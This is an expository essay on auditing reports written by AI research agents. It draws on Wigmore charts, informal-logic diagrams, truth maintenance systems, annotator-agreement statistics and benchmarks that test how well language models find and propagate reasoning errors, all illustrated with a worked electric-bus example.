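$$L=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,h+P(\bar E\mid H)\,f}{P(E\mid\bar H)\,h+P(\bar E\mid\bar H)\,f}=\frac{0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.3}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.3}=\frac{0.78}{0.42}\approx1.9$$

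The ratio has fallen from 4 to about 1.9, and the probability of *H* from 80% to 65%.

Each further step weakens it again. If a research agent summarises the article with the same error rates, the ratio falls to about 1.4, and a summary of that summary lowers it to about 1.2. Schum and Martin find that a chain of this kind is never stronger than its weakest link, wherever that link is. Even if a new transformer proved *H* with certainty, the article could not give a ratio above 0.9/0.3, or 3.

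The ratio of 4 also doesn't show how common the fact is. A fact with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01 has the same ratio, but a report of it from the same magazine has a ratio of only 0.324/0.306, or about 1.06. When a fact is this rare, most reports of it are false alarms. For the ratio to stay above 3, the magazine's false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.45% instead of 30%. An unusual finding in a report therefore needs a much better source than an ordinary finding does.

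All of this assumes independence, meaning that once one knows whether there is a new transformer, the chance that the source reports one does not depend on whether *H* is true. Suppose the source is instead a charger salesman, who has most reason to invent a transformer when a depot lacks the capacity. If his false-alarm rate is 30% at depots with enough capacity but 90% at the others, the ratio becomes 0.78/0.90, or 0.87. His report still makes a new transformer somewhat more likely, and a new transformer still favours *H*, but his report now counts slightly against *H*.

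A similar problem arises when several sources report the same fact. If a second magazine with the same error rates reports the transformer independently, the combined ratio rises from 1.9 to 2.8. Multiplying the two ratios would give 3.4, which is too high because both articles are about the same transformer. If the second magazine copied the first, the ratio stays at 1.9. A chart would have two squares beneath the claim in either case, so the official needs ancillary evidence about where each article got its information.

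People often make this mistake when they judge evidence as a whole. Schum and Martin had 20 students evaluate written testimony in 12 invented criminal cases. When the students rated each piece of testimony with a single number, they gave the second of two witnesses who said the same thing about as much weight as the first. In another condition, the students estimated the probabilities behind each step and the researchers combined them with a formula, which gave the second witness much less weight. The formula may partly explain the difference, though Schum and Martin credit the students' own estimates. The experiment tested only whether the students' judgements were consistent, because invented cases have no correct answer.

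An auditor rarely knows a source's error rates, and a legal case is a one-off event without statistics. Schum uses the ancillary evidence to estimate the rates, then varies them to see how much the result changes. For the bus report, rough numbers are enough to show that a figure two summaries away from its source deserves little weight.

### Labour, size and subjective judgement

The usual objection is that charting takes too long. Roberts and Aitken estimate that a fairly complete analysis of a decided case needs 250–300 propositions, and that charting a whole case could take days or weeks. A teacher who uses the method calls the process "painstaking" in the blog post *Charting Evidence Arguments in the Classroom* (2011).

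Defenders reply that nobody has to chart everything. According to Roberts and Aitken, a chart of 20 or 30 propositions can already be useful, and most law graduates learn the basics in 10 to 12 hours of teaching. They consider the top of the chart the most useful part for the time it takes, since writing down what a conclusion needs is quick. In the bus report, this step alone shows that nobody has discussed the purchase price. Software that draws such structures from a model's text could reduce the work further.

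Large charts are also hard to read. One student's chart was 37 feet long, and Goodwin received another with 613 propositions. A chart of that size defeats Wigmore's purpose of letting someone take in all the evidence at once. The usual remedy is a short master chart with a separate chart for each important branch. Schum and Kadane divided the Sacco and Vanzetti evidence into 28 parts.

Another objection is that Wigmore's marks for strength record one person's impressions and have no common scale. Roberts and Aitken worry that a doubtful judgement may look settled once it is on the chart, so they recommend leaving the marks out. Wigmore accepted that a chart can't show people what they ought to believe, but he thought they still gained by seeing how they had reached their beliefs.

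A chart without the marks is still subjective. Leclerc, Vergès and Vial (2022), in *Turning a graphical method of evidential reasoning into an operational tool*, tried a simplified version with 15 French magistrates and the files of two real criminal cases. In one case, a neighbour was accused of a stabbing. The researchers' chart had six main facts for guilt and three for innocence, and some magistrates said this selection favoured the prosecution. They also objected to the wording "may have been present", because the suspect either was there or was not. A third of the magistrates thought the evidence was insufficient to convict, and the appeal court had acquitted the man.

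The charts also left out evidence that was missing from the file. The police had never found the knife, and they had not followed up a report of someone leaving the building and getting into a green car. Both gaps mattered to the magistrates, but a chart built upwards from the available evidence had no place for them. An auditor of a research agent's report has the same difficulty with searches the agent never ran. The auditor can find some of these gaps by first listing what the conclusion needs, as the missing purchase price shows, but only if the list includes the right items.

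The method did make the magistrates' reasoning clearer. In the other case, a hotel maid accused of stealing a watch said she had entered the room only to close a window, which investigators estimated would take 25 seconds. A police summary of the camera footage put her in the room for two minutes, but the detailed log gave 18 seconds. Charting the two documents side by side brought out the conflict and showed that the log deserved more weight. But Leclerc and colleagues are pessimistic about routine use, because even simple cases easily produced more than 100 items. They had no comparison group, so the study can't show whether charting leads to more accurate verdicts.

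### The chart as a way of meeting objections

Goodwin defends the chart on different grounds, arguing that its main use is to test whether an argument can withstand objections, and that the generalisations matter much less. Wigmore usually left them out, since anyone who doubts an inference can equally doubt the generalisation behind it. Toulmin's later model of argument includes them as a separate element.

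In Goodwin's example, a man suspected of a stabbing has blood on his cloak. The generalisation linking the two would be that people with bloody cloaks have probably been involved in stabbings, which is hard to judge and may well be false. It is more useful to ask how else the blood could have got there. He may have sacrificed a chicken, but a neighbour testifies that he is an atheist and never makes sacrifices. He may have had a nosebleed, but a doctor has examined his nose and found nothing wrong. The chart puts objections on the left and answers on the right, so an unanswered objection is easy to see.

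For claim 5, the official could replace G1 with questions such as "What else uses power at night?" and "Which buses are out after midnight?" The depot manager can answer these more easily than whether G1 is true in general. For claim 8, writing out G2 in full first may still help, because that makes the missing purchase price easier to notice.

Goodwin admits that the chart works less well when a rival theory explains many pieces of evidence at once. If the theory is that someone else committed the crime and framed the suspect, the chart-maker has to attach the same explanation to every piece of testimony. Charting a model's report can run into the same problem. Suppose the model had opened a document about the wrong depot and taken the grid figure, the charger size and the number of buses from it. That one mistake would undermine claims 1, 2 and 4, but the chart would show it as three separate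 objections.

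## Diagramming premises and conclusions: methods from informal logic

In the official's chart of the bus report, claims 1 and 2 join beneath claim 3 just as claims 6 and 7 join beneath claim 8. But claim 3 loses all its support if claim 1 is false, while claim 8 keeps some if claim 7 is false. Informal logic, the study of arguments in everyday language, has a type of diagram that shows this difference.

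### Four patterns of support

In his textbook *Practical Logic* (1950), the philosopher Monroe Beardsley diagrammed arguments by numbering the statements in a text and drawing an arrow from each reason to its conclusion. He named the serial, convergent and divergent patterns, and Stephen Thomas added the term "linked" in the 1970s. *Argument diagramming in logic, law and artificial intelligence* (Reed, Walton and Macagno, 2007) traces the idea of diagramming arguments back to Richard Whately, an archbishop of Dublin who drew them as trees in the 1830s.

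| Pattern | Structure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | A conclusion is also a premise for a further conclusion | Claim 3 follows from claims 1 and 2 and helps to support claim 5 |
| Linked | The premises support the conclusion only together | Claims 1 and 2 support claim 3 |
| Convergent | Each premise supports the conclusion separately | Claims 6 and 7 support claim 8 |
| Divergent | One premise supports several conclusions | Claim 3 supports claim 5 and, in a longer report, "the city should order 40 chargers" |

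In the notation that Jacquette (2011) describes in *Enhancing the Diagramming Method in Informal Logic*, linked premises have a plus sign between them and share one arrow, while convergent premises have an arrow each:

```
(1) + (2)
---------
    |
    v
   (3) + (4)
   ---------
       |
       v
      (5)   (6)   (7)
        \    |    /
         v   v   v
            (8)
```

Jacquette tells the patterns apart by removing a premise and considering whether the conclusion still has adequate support. Without claim 1, claim 3 loses its support, because the number of buses can't be worked out from the size of a charger. Claim 5 then loses its support too, because the two steps are serial. Without claim 7, the city still has lower running costs as a reason to buy. Divergence matters because an auditor who follows the bad grid figure from claim 3 to claim 5 and stops there would miss the order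 for 40 chargers.

The diagram doesn't show how much support claim 8 loses. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, describes a formula by Selinger that puts numbers on this. Each claim gets a degree of acceptability from 0 to 1, with ½ for a claim that is neither acceptable nor unacceptable. Premises that work together are multiplied, and they give no support unless the product exceeds ½. If claim 2 has a degree of 0.95 and claim 1, which has no source, has ½, the product is 0.475 and claim 3 gets nothing. Two independent arguments that would separately give a conclusion the degrees *x* and *y* combine as

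$$x\oplus y=2x+2y-2xy-1.$$

If claims 6 and 7 each support claim 8 to degree ¾, together they support it to degree ⅞, so losing claim 7 would lower that support to ¾. But the philosopher John Pollock doubted that independent reasons add up and counted only the strongest. On his view, losing claim 7 would not weaken claim 8. Hitchcock regards this as an unresolved conflict of intuitions.

### Disagreement about linked and convergent support

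In the diagram, claim 5 is one of three separate reasons. That is fair if the city would pay for a grid upgrade. If the city would buy only buses that it can charge at once, claim 5 is linked to the other two reasons, and claim 8 loses its support if the grid figure is wrong. Whether the recommendation holds can therefore depend on how the auditor draws one arrow.

Philosophers have proposed several tests for deciding such cases. *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures* (Yu and Zenker, 2022) discusses five that Douglas Walton collected. In four of them, the analyst supposes that one premise is false or unknown, and calls the argument linked if the conclusion then has no support, or not enough. In the fifth, the argument is linked if the premises support the conclusion much more strongly together than separately.

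These tests can give different results. Suppose claims 6 and 7 were the only reasons for claim 8, and nobody knew whether electric buses were cheaper to run. Residents' wish for quiet would still be some reason to buy them, so a test for "no support" classifies the argument as convergent. But that wish alone would hardly justify a new fleet, so a test for "not enough support" classifies the same argument as linked.

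Yu and Zenker object that an analyst must judge an argument's strength to apply any of these tests, although the point of finding the structure was to prepare for that judgement. *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure* (Yu, 2025) gives the example of arguing that an air conditioner is better than a fan because it is cheaper and easier to install. Most readers would see two separate reasons. But both are false, so setting either aside leaves no support, and one of the tests wrongly classes them as linked. This fault is serious for an auditor, who needs the structure most when some of the claims are false. Yu proposes looking instead at how many standard forms of argument the premises fit.

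Other philosophers doubt that the distinction is worth keeping. In *On the Distinction between Convergent and Linked Arguments* (1991), Conway argued that nobody had made it both clear and important. Freeman answered Yu and Zenker's criticism of his account in *Reply to Yu and Zenker* (2024). Hitchcock finds the distinction useful, but thinks there may be "no fact of the matter" about how it applies to a particular argument. He advises against testing an argument's structure by the effect of losing a premise, because someone who has worked out that effect has already evaluated the argument.

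That is good advice for an audit, because the auditor needs to know what would remain of claim 8 without claim 5, not the right label for claim 5. Until the city says whether it would pay for an upgrade, the auditor can use a notation from *Diagramming Objections to Independent Premises* (Woods, 2011). Woods observes that public arguments most often list reasons without indicating how they combine, and draws these arguments with one split-tailed arrow, which leaves both readings open.

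### An error in the rule between two true claims

Beardsley's arrows don't show what kind of inference links a premise to a conclusion. Jacquette points out that "if it rains, the roofs are wet; it is raining; so the roofs are wet" has the same diagram as an argument about who is taller than whom. The diagram therefore has no place for an auditor to record what is wrong with a step.

Stephen Toulmin added the missing parts in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Suppose the bus report also estimates the city's savings:

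| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | This city will save $600,000 a year |
| Data | The facts offered for it | Another city saves 30 cents per kilometre, and buses here drive 2 million kilometres a year |
| Warrant | The rule that connects the data to the claim | Savings in one city are a guide to savings in another |
| Backing | The reason to trust the rule | Several cities have reported similar savings |
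| Qualifier | How firmly the claim follows | Probably |
| Rebuttal | An exception | Unless electricity costs much more here |

Both facts may be true, and 0.30 times 2 million is 600,000, but the claim is still false if electricity costs twice as much here. A checker who compares every figure with its source would find nothing wrong, because the error is in a rule that the report never states. It is a native error, and correcting an earlier claim won't fix it.

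Pollock later distinguished two ways to attack an argument. A *rebutting* attack gives a reason to think the conclusion false, while an *undercutting* attack gives a reason to distrust the step from premises to conclusion. Reed and colleagues describe his example of an undercutting attack, in which an object looks red under a red light. Because of the light, the object's appearance is no longer good evidence of its colour, though the object may still be red.

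An auditor needs to distinguish evidence that undercuts a claim from evidence that rebuts it. If claim 1 cited a page about the depot that doesn't mention the grid, finding this out would undercut the claim, but the connection might still deliver 2 megawatts. The electricity company's letter rebuts the claim. The discovery that Deloitte had cited invented books only undercut its claims.

### Critical questions for a cited source

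Walton collected recurring forms of argument, which he called argument schemes, and gave each one a list of critical questions for checking the usual ways that arguments of that form fail. One scheme is the appeal to expert opinion, in which a claim is taken as plausibly true because an expert in the relevant field asserts it. Many citations are arguments of this kind.

Suppose the source for claim 2 is an article by an engineer at a bus manufacturer. Walton's six questions for this scheme then look like this:

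| Topic | Question about the source for claim 2 |
|---|---|
| Expertise | How much does the engineer know? |
| Field | Does the engineer's expertise cover charging, or only motors? |
| Opinion | Does the article really give 50 kilowatts, and for buses of this size? |
| Trustworthiness | Does the manufacturer also sell chargers? |
| Consistency | Do other engineers give similar figures? |
| Evidence | Does the figure come from measurements? |

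The question about opinion matters especially in a report by a language model, because the model can misreport an excellent source. Deloitte's review failed on this question when it quoted words that were not in the court order. Confirming that a cited work exists doesn't answer any of the six questions.

### Retracting a claim by computer

Someone who corrects a diagram by hand has to follow the arrows from the false claim and decide which other claims must be withdrawn. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a program that does this, called a *truth maintenance system*. It stores each belief with its justifications. A justification is a set of other beliefs that together are enough to support the belief. A belief is "in" if every member of at least one of its justifications is in, and "out" otherwise. Leaf claims that the user accepts start as in.

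Linked premises share a justification. If an auditor decides that claim 8 needs claims 5, 6 and 7 together, the records for the bus report are:

```
claim 3: {1, 2}
claim 5: {3, 4}
claim 8: {5, 6, 7}
```

When the auditor withdraws claim 1, a system of this type works as follows:

1. It marks claim 1 as out.
2. It looks for justifications that contain claim 1. The only one is {1, 2}, so it marks claim 3 as out.
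3. It does the same for whatever used claim 3, and so on, which puts claims 5 and 8 out.
4. It goes back over claims 3, 5 and 8 and restores any that have another justification whose members are all in. None of them has one, so all three stay out.

Claims 2, 4, 6 and 7 stay in, and the program never has to examine them. It marks every affected claim out before restoring any, so two claims that support each other can't keep each other in.

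Suppose the records also contain the company's figure of 0.5 megawatts (claim 9) and a finding that each bus needs only two hours of charging in a ten-hour night (claim 10). The depot can supply 100 charger-hours a night, and the fleet needs 38 × 2, or 76. Claim 5 therefore has a second justification, {2, 4, 9, 10}. At the last step the program restores claim 5, and then claim 8, while claim 3 stays out.

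A claim marked "out" lacks support, but it isn't necessarily false. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) stresses this difference between not believing something and believing the opposite. It also separates the part of a program that draws inferences from the part that records them. The records show that "40 buses can charge at once" has lost its support, but somebody still has to redo the division to get 10.

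De Kleer's own system labels each claim with every set of basic assumptions from which it follows. The labels in the extended bus report are:

| Claim | Sets of assumptions |
|---|---|
| 3 | {1, 2} |
| 5 | {1, 2, 4} and {2, 4, 9, 10} |
| 8 | {1, 2, 4, 6, 7} and {2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10} |

An auditor who doubts claim 1 can look in the table for the claims that survive without it, which are those with at least one set that doesn't contain 1. Claims 1 and 9 contradict each other, so the system records {1, 9} as a "nogood", a set of claims that can't both be true. Unlike earlier systems, De Kleer's doesn't require all current beliefs to be consistent, so it can keep both grid figures and work out the consequences of each.

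The labels can also help trace a false conclusion back to its possible causes. De Kleer had worked on finding faults in electronic circuits, where each assumption is that a particular component works. If a prediction conflicts with a measurement, at least one of the components behind the prediction must be faulty. Suppose the depot manager says that the power trips whenever an eleventh bus plugs in. This contradicts claim 3, whose label is {1, 2}, so if the arithmetic is right, the grid figure or the charger size must be wrong. The contradiction doesn't cast doubt on the number of buses or their running costs.

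### Reasons against, and who has to prove what

Truth maintenance handles claim 3 well but is too crude for claim 8, the recommendation. With the single justification {5, 6, 7}, the recommendation is withdrawn if residents turn out not to mind the noise. If 5, 6 and 7 are separate justifications, it is kept even when residents' wish for quiet is the only reason left. Neither result is sensible, because the reasons for the recommendation have to be weighed together with any reasons against it.

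In Carneades, a formal model of argument from 2007, each claim has arguments for and against it, and an argument works only if all its premises hold (Gordon 2007, *Visualizing Carneades Argument Graphs*). The user chooses a proof standard for each claim. Under "scintilla of evidence", one working argument in favour is enough. Under "best argument", a working argument in favour must outrank every working argument against. "Dialectical validity" requires a working argument in favour and none against.

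Suppose the grid figure has been rejected and the council has added an objection to claim 8, that the city would have to pay for an upgrade. Lower running costs and quieter streets still support the claim. Claim 8 meets the "scintilla of evidence" standard but fails "dialectical validity". It meets the "best argument" standard only if the council ranks the running costs or the quiet above the price of the upgrade. In Carneades, people supply this ranking. Carneades also compares arguments one at a time, so the two benefits count together only if the user combines them into one argument.

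Gordon redrew Wigmore's chart of the Umilian murder case in this way, using the best-argument standard. One intermediate claim lost one of its three supports because a premise behind that support had equally strong arguments for and against it. The claim was still accepted because both remaining supports outranked the only argument against it.

In the model, the type of premise also determines who has the burden of proof. An ordinary premise needs support if nobody has accepted it. An assumption holds until someone questions it, and an exception matters only once someone has shown that it applies. If the auditor treats claim 1 as an ordinary premise, claim 3 fails immediately, even if nobody knows the true figure yet. If the auditor treats claim 1 as an assumption, claim 3 stands until someone asks where the 2-megawatt figure came from. A reader who doesn't question an unsourced figure is,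 in effect, treating it as an assumption.

### Whether people draw the same arrows

These procedures are exact once the arrows are in place, but a finished report doesn't include arrows, and people who add them often disagree. Researchers measure their agreement with statistics such as kappa and alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Annotators agree more on what the claims are than on which claims support which. In *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024), agreement (alpha) was 0.81 for the parts of an argument and 0.58 for the relations between them. Agreement on relations was lower partly because disagreements about the parts carry over to the relations. For Chinese student essays, *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.95 for where each unit begins and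 ends and 0.68 for the relations.

Raw percentages overstate agreement between annotators. *A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German* (2020), which covers German peer reviews by students, reports 94% agreement on support relations but an alpha of only 0.49. Annotators marked about 7% of the possible pairs as support, so two people drawing arrows at random at that rate would agree on more than 85% of pairs. The published figures imply that when one annotator drew an arrow, another drew the same one only about 50–60% of the time. A similar calculation for *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016), which reports 92% agreement and a kappa of 0.71, gives about 75%.

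Two readers are less likely to agree on a whole chain of arrows than on any one arrow. If a second reader has an independent 75% chance of drawing each of the three arrows from claim 1 to claim 8, the chance of drawing all three is 0.75³, or 42%. The word "so" makes the arrows in the bus report easier to find, but many reports don't mark their inferences as clearly. Serial arguments may also be harder to agree on than others. *End-to-End Argument Mining for Discussion Threads* (2018) reports a kappa of 0.42 for relations in the first round of annotation, and annotators were less likely to agree where one premise supported another.

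I know of no figures for how well annotators agree on the long reports that research agents write, but scholarly papers are fairly similar. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.80 for identifying claims, though on only 60 sentences. Annotators agreed much less (0.46) on how to classify the relation that a claim asserts between two things.

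Unstated premises cause further disagreement. The step from claim 7 to claim 8 needs the premise that electric buses are quieter than diesel ones, which the bus report never states. Jacquette writes such premises in brackets and recommends choosing them charitably, to make the argument as good as possible. This suits a student trying to understand a philosopher, but an auditor who does it may repair the report's argument and then credit the model with the repair, so each added premise needs its own check.

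Such gaps are common. In *Similarity-weighted Construction of Contextualized Commonsense Knowledge Graphs for Knowledge-intense Argumentation Tasks* (2023), two annotators judged whether short arguments involved unstated common knowledge, and both answered no for only 6% of them. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators of difficult passages agreed that something was missing but not on whether it was a premise or the conclusion. Agreement in that study depended mainly on who the annotators were. Three of the five agreed well with one another (kappas of up to 0.80), while the other two agreed less with the rest.

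### Language models as annotators

Language models can now produce these diagrams from ordinary text. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) describe a system that finds the statements in an argument, selects the relevant ones and identifies how they are related. It outputs a graph without loops that shows support, attacks on a claim and undercutting. They checked its output by hand on textbook arguments and compared it with existing annotated collections, and they think the approach could work on a large scale. Textbook arguments are easier to diagram than research reports, though, because they are short and chosen to illustrate a structure.

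*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which tests models from Llama to GPT-5.2, attributes the task's difficulty to unstated premises and to fine distinctions between support, attack and neutrality. People also disagree on these points. According to *AMELIA* (2025), further training on annotated arguments has improved models' labelling of both statements and relations. But a model trained on one group's annotations also learns that group's way of reading, so a low score against another group's annotations may reflect a reasonable difference of interpretation.

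An auditor who uses such a system should worry more about missing arrows than extra ones. An extra arrow from claim 1 to claim 7 would lead to one unnecessary check of what residents want. If the arrow from claim 1 to claim 3 is missing, withdrawing the grid figure leaves the 40 buses, the overnight charging and the recommendation all marked as sound.

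## Tests of checking each claim against its premises

An auditor who knows that a claim is false can use a dependency graph to find every claim that depends on it, but someone has to find the false claim first. Researchers have tested how well language models find false claims mostly on mathematics and puzzles, where people rarely disagree about which step is wrong.

### Finding the first error

In the simplest test, a model reads a chain of reasoning and tries to identify the first wrong step. That step is the most useful to find because later steps may be wrong only because of it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 chains for this test. PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote the chains while solving five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or working out who holds which object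 after a series of swaps. In one chain, it was sorting four words and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. Its final answer was still right, so checking only the answer would not have revealed the mistake.

For four of the five puzzles, at least three people looked for the first mistake in each chain, and they agreed almost perfectly (alphas of about 0.98 or higher). The models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of the five models, was right on only 40% of the chains when it read each chain as a whole and 53% when it judged one step at a time. Judging steps separately also produced more false alarms, probably because each judgement is another chance to report a mistake that isn't there.

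Reasoning models have since become much better at this. In 2026, von Recum and colleagues ran the same test on newer models, including OpenAI's o3. The table gives the percentage of chains each model got right. The middle column shows GPT-4's best score from the three methods that Tyen and colleagues tried. In the third method, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning about each step.

| Puzzle | GPT-4, whole chain | GPT-4, best method | o3 |
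|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 35 | 44 | 64 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 62 | 91 | 92 |
| Logical deduction | 41 | 68 | 83 |
| Arithmetic | 44 | 44 | 91 |
| Closing brackets | 17 | 44 | 89 |

Von Recum and colleagues compare o3 with the first column, a comparison that overstates the progress. On the swapped objects, GPT-4 nearly matched o3 when it reasoned about each step. But the same method cut GPT-4's score on logical deduction to 10%, so it was not reliable. On arithmetic and brackets, no method brought GPT-4 close to o3.

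The chains in BIG-Bench Mistake average between 5 and 25 steps, depending on the puzzle. Models do worse on long records of agents at work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best score for naming the exact step of the first mistake was 63% on short runs of scientific analysis and 27% on long software-engineering runs. The tasks differ in more than length, so length may not be the only cause. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 22% of the software runs and came within three steps of it in 49%. An answer within three steps is still useful, because a person can read the seven steps centered on it much faster than a whole run.

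Judging whether a step is correct is also easier than finding the first error. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers tool-using agents, the strongest model judged 82% of steps correctly but found the first error only 66% of the time.

These scores mean little without a simple guess to compare them with. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) collects records of AI systems doing scientific research, and 68% of the first errors in those records were in the first step. Always guessing the first step would therefore score 68%.

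### Giving the checker only the premises

Mukherjee and colleagues suspected that models miss errors partly because the rest of the text distracts them. Their method shows the checker only a step's premises. It has three stages:

1. A model reads everything up to a given step and lists the step's premises.
2. A model looks for arithmetic mistakes in the step by itself, then checks whether the step is consistent with its premises. A step that fails either check is a native error.
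3. A program follows the arrows. If a step passed both checks but one of its premises is wrong, the program labels it an inherited error.

In the bus report, claims 3 and 5 would pass the second stage, and the program would catch them only if claim 1 had failed. But claim 1 contains no arithmetic and has no premises to contradict. The checker can compare a starting figure in a mathematics problem with the question, but someone has to compare a report's starting figure with a source before the method can catch the errors that follow from it.

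To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, solve problems from four mathematics collections, and sampled both right and wrong solutions. OpenAI's o1-preview then labelled the premises and errors to provide an answer key. The researchers checked 71 labels of each kind by hand and disagreed with 4 premise labels and 5 error labels, so perhaps 6 or 7% of the answer key is wrong.

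Finding premises was the easy part. Three of the larger models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o) found over 90% of the premises in 10 of 12 tests, and at least 88% in the other two. Between 14% and 31% of the premises they named were not in the answer key, but an extra premise does less harm than a missing one. Asking for all of a step's premises at once generally worked better than asking about each earlier step separately. When asked separately, models often included premises of premises too.

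These scores look better than the agreement between people who annotate essays. But steps in a mathematical solution often refer explicitly to what they use, as in "setting these equal gives", and few sentences in a report do.

The next table covers wrong solutions to grade-school problems from a collection called GSM8K. It gives the percentage of steps of each kind that a model labelled correctly.

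| Model | What it saw | Correct steps | Native errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Full text | 96 | 48 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94 | 55 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Full text | 97 | 61 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises only | 89 | 75 | 58 |

Detection of inherited errors improved most, but the smaller context may not be the only cause. The full-text checker had to pick "correct" or one of the error types in a single answer, while the premise method splits the check into narrower questions and uses a program to assign the "inherited" label. A fairer comparison would have given the full-text checker the same narrow questions.

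Better premise-finding would not help much either. When Mukherjee and colleagues supplied the premises from the answer key, GPT-4o caught 42% of the inherited errors and Llama 56%, slightly less than when the models found the premises themselves. The weak point is the second stage, because if the checker misses a native error, the program has no basis for flagging anything built on it.

The method also flags more sound steps. Suppose GPT-4o checked a report with 190 sound claims and 10 inherited errors, and performed as it did here. Given the full text, it would catch one inherited error and wrongly flag about 8 sound claims. Given only each claim's premises, it would catch four or five errors and wrongly flag about 11 sound claims. Llama would catch about six errors but wrongly flag 21 sound claims.

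Harder problems made this worse. On correct solutions to competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B accepted 96% of the steps when given the full text but only 78% when given the premises alone. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91% to 51%, which is too low for a useful checker. GPT-4o fell from 99% to 92%.

### Planted errors and real ones

Mukherjee and colleagues also had GPT-4o plant mistakes in correct solutions and adjust the later steps to fit. On GSM8K, when checking steps against their premises, GPT-4o correctly labelled 87% of the steps in solutions with planted mistakes, compared with 65% in solutions whose mistakes occurred naturally. All seven models they tested did better on planted mistakes, in all four collections and with both methods.

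Some of this gap may come from the choice of problems and the scoring rather than from the errors themselves. The planted errors were in problems that Llama 3.1 8B had solved, while the real ones were in problems it had failed, which were probably harder. The scores also include correct steps, so a solution with more of those is easier to label. Still, an auditor checks reasoning that went wrong without planted errors, so scores on planted errors are likely to be too optimistic.

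Researchers often plant errors so that they know exactly where each one is. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) includes a test on 450 chains of medical reasoning, half of them with a planted error. The test uses the position of the planted error as the right answer, so a doctor doesn't have to read every chain.

### Accepting only claims that have passed

A checker can also ignore any earlier claim that has failed. You, Xue and colleagues (2025) built a method called ARES on this idea in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*. One of their puzzles lists rules for turning one symbol into another. At claim 7, the reasoning chain obtains SG with a rule that isn't on the list. At claim 8, it uses a listed rule to turn SG into C6. A checker given all the earlier claims gave claim 8 full marks. ARES gave it zero, because claim 7 had failed and SG was no longer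 available.

ARES also handles claims that are only probably true. It runs through the text many times. In each run, it accepts each starting claim with a probability the user sets. For each later claim, a language model rates how strongly the claims accepted so far support it, and ARES accepts the claim with a probability equal to that rating. A claim's score is its average rating over all the runs.

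Suppose the auditor gives the grid figure a 30% chance of being right and the charger size and fleet size 95% each, and the model scores both inferences at 100%. Claim 3 depends on claims 1 and 2, so its score is 0.30 × 0.95, or about 0.29. Claim 5 also depends on claim 4, which lowers its score to about 0.27. Both scores are low even though both inferences are sound, as an auditor would want.

However, the auditor has to supply the 30%. ARES assumes that someone else has checked the starting claims, and in You and colleagues' trials it worked best when those claims were given a probability of 100%. That setting makes sense in a puzzle whose rules are true by definition, but in the bus report it would give claims 1, 3 and 5 the highest score. The score also doesn't separate native from inherited errors, so a reader who saw low scores for claims 7 and 8 in the puzzle would not know that only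 claim 7 needs repair.

You et al. measured performance with an F1 score, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The figures below use GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, as the judge.

| Test material | ARES | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol puzzles with a missing rule | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Recipes with a missing ingredient or action | 0.63 | 0.59 |
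| PRMBench (existing reasoning collection) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| DeltaBench (existing reasoning collection) | 0.71 | 0.70 |

ARES had a large advantage on puzzles that the researchers built so that errors would spread. It stayed above 0.89 even with 50 steps, while the alternatives dropped to between 0.3 and 0.4. On the existing collections it had no real advantage. The researchers explain that errors spread less there, and that annotators did not always label those that did. Of the four test sets, the recipes are closest to ordinary prose, and ARES scored lowest on them.

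The "guarantees" in the paper's title mean only that, with enough runs, a score will be close to the one that infinitely many runs would give. If the language model misjudges which claims support which, more runs won't correct the error.

A checker that passes verdicts along a chain can also spread its own mistakes. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a checker that wrongly rejected one early statement and then labelled many later steps as inherited errors. Only 60% of the errors it reported in that chain were real. An auditor who sees a long run of inherited errors should therefore recheck the claim at the start before deleting anything.

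A logic solver can check each inference in place of the model. It is a program that works out exactly what follows from a set of formal statements. *LogicTrack* (2026) uses one to check each step against its stated premises and earlier verified conclusions. The solver checks formal statements reliably, but a language model still has to translate each step into formal logic, and the solver can't detect when a translation changes the step's meaning.

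### Deleting false claims without leaving orphans

An editor could delete every claim that looks doubtful instead of labelling errors. Rubin-Toles and colleagues studied how to do this without leaving conclusions whose supporting claims have been deleted.

They measure doubt by having a model answer the same question five more times. A claim's risk is the share of those answers that omit it, so a claim that appears in four of the five has a risk of 0.2. Suppose the figures of 2 megawatts and 40 buses each appear in only one of five other bus reports. Claims 1 and 3 then each have a risk of 0.8. Suppose also that four of the five reports reach the same conclusions from other invented figures. Claims 5 and 8 then each have a risk of only 0.2. The sourced claims appear in all five reports and have a risk of 0.

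If the editor deletes every claim with a risk of 0.4 or more, claims 1 and 3 disappear. The report keeps the conclusion that the whole fleet can charge overnight but loses the reasons for it. This makes the report worse, because readers can no longer see the figure that would have exposed the mistake.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues' stricter standard, coherent factuality, rules this out by requiring each claim to be deducible from what precedes it. Their filter uses a dependency graph drawn by GPT-4o and keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim depends on. In the bus report, removing claim 3 therefore also removes claims 5 and 8, leaving the four sourced claims.

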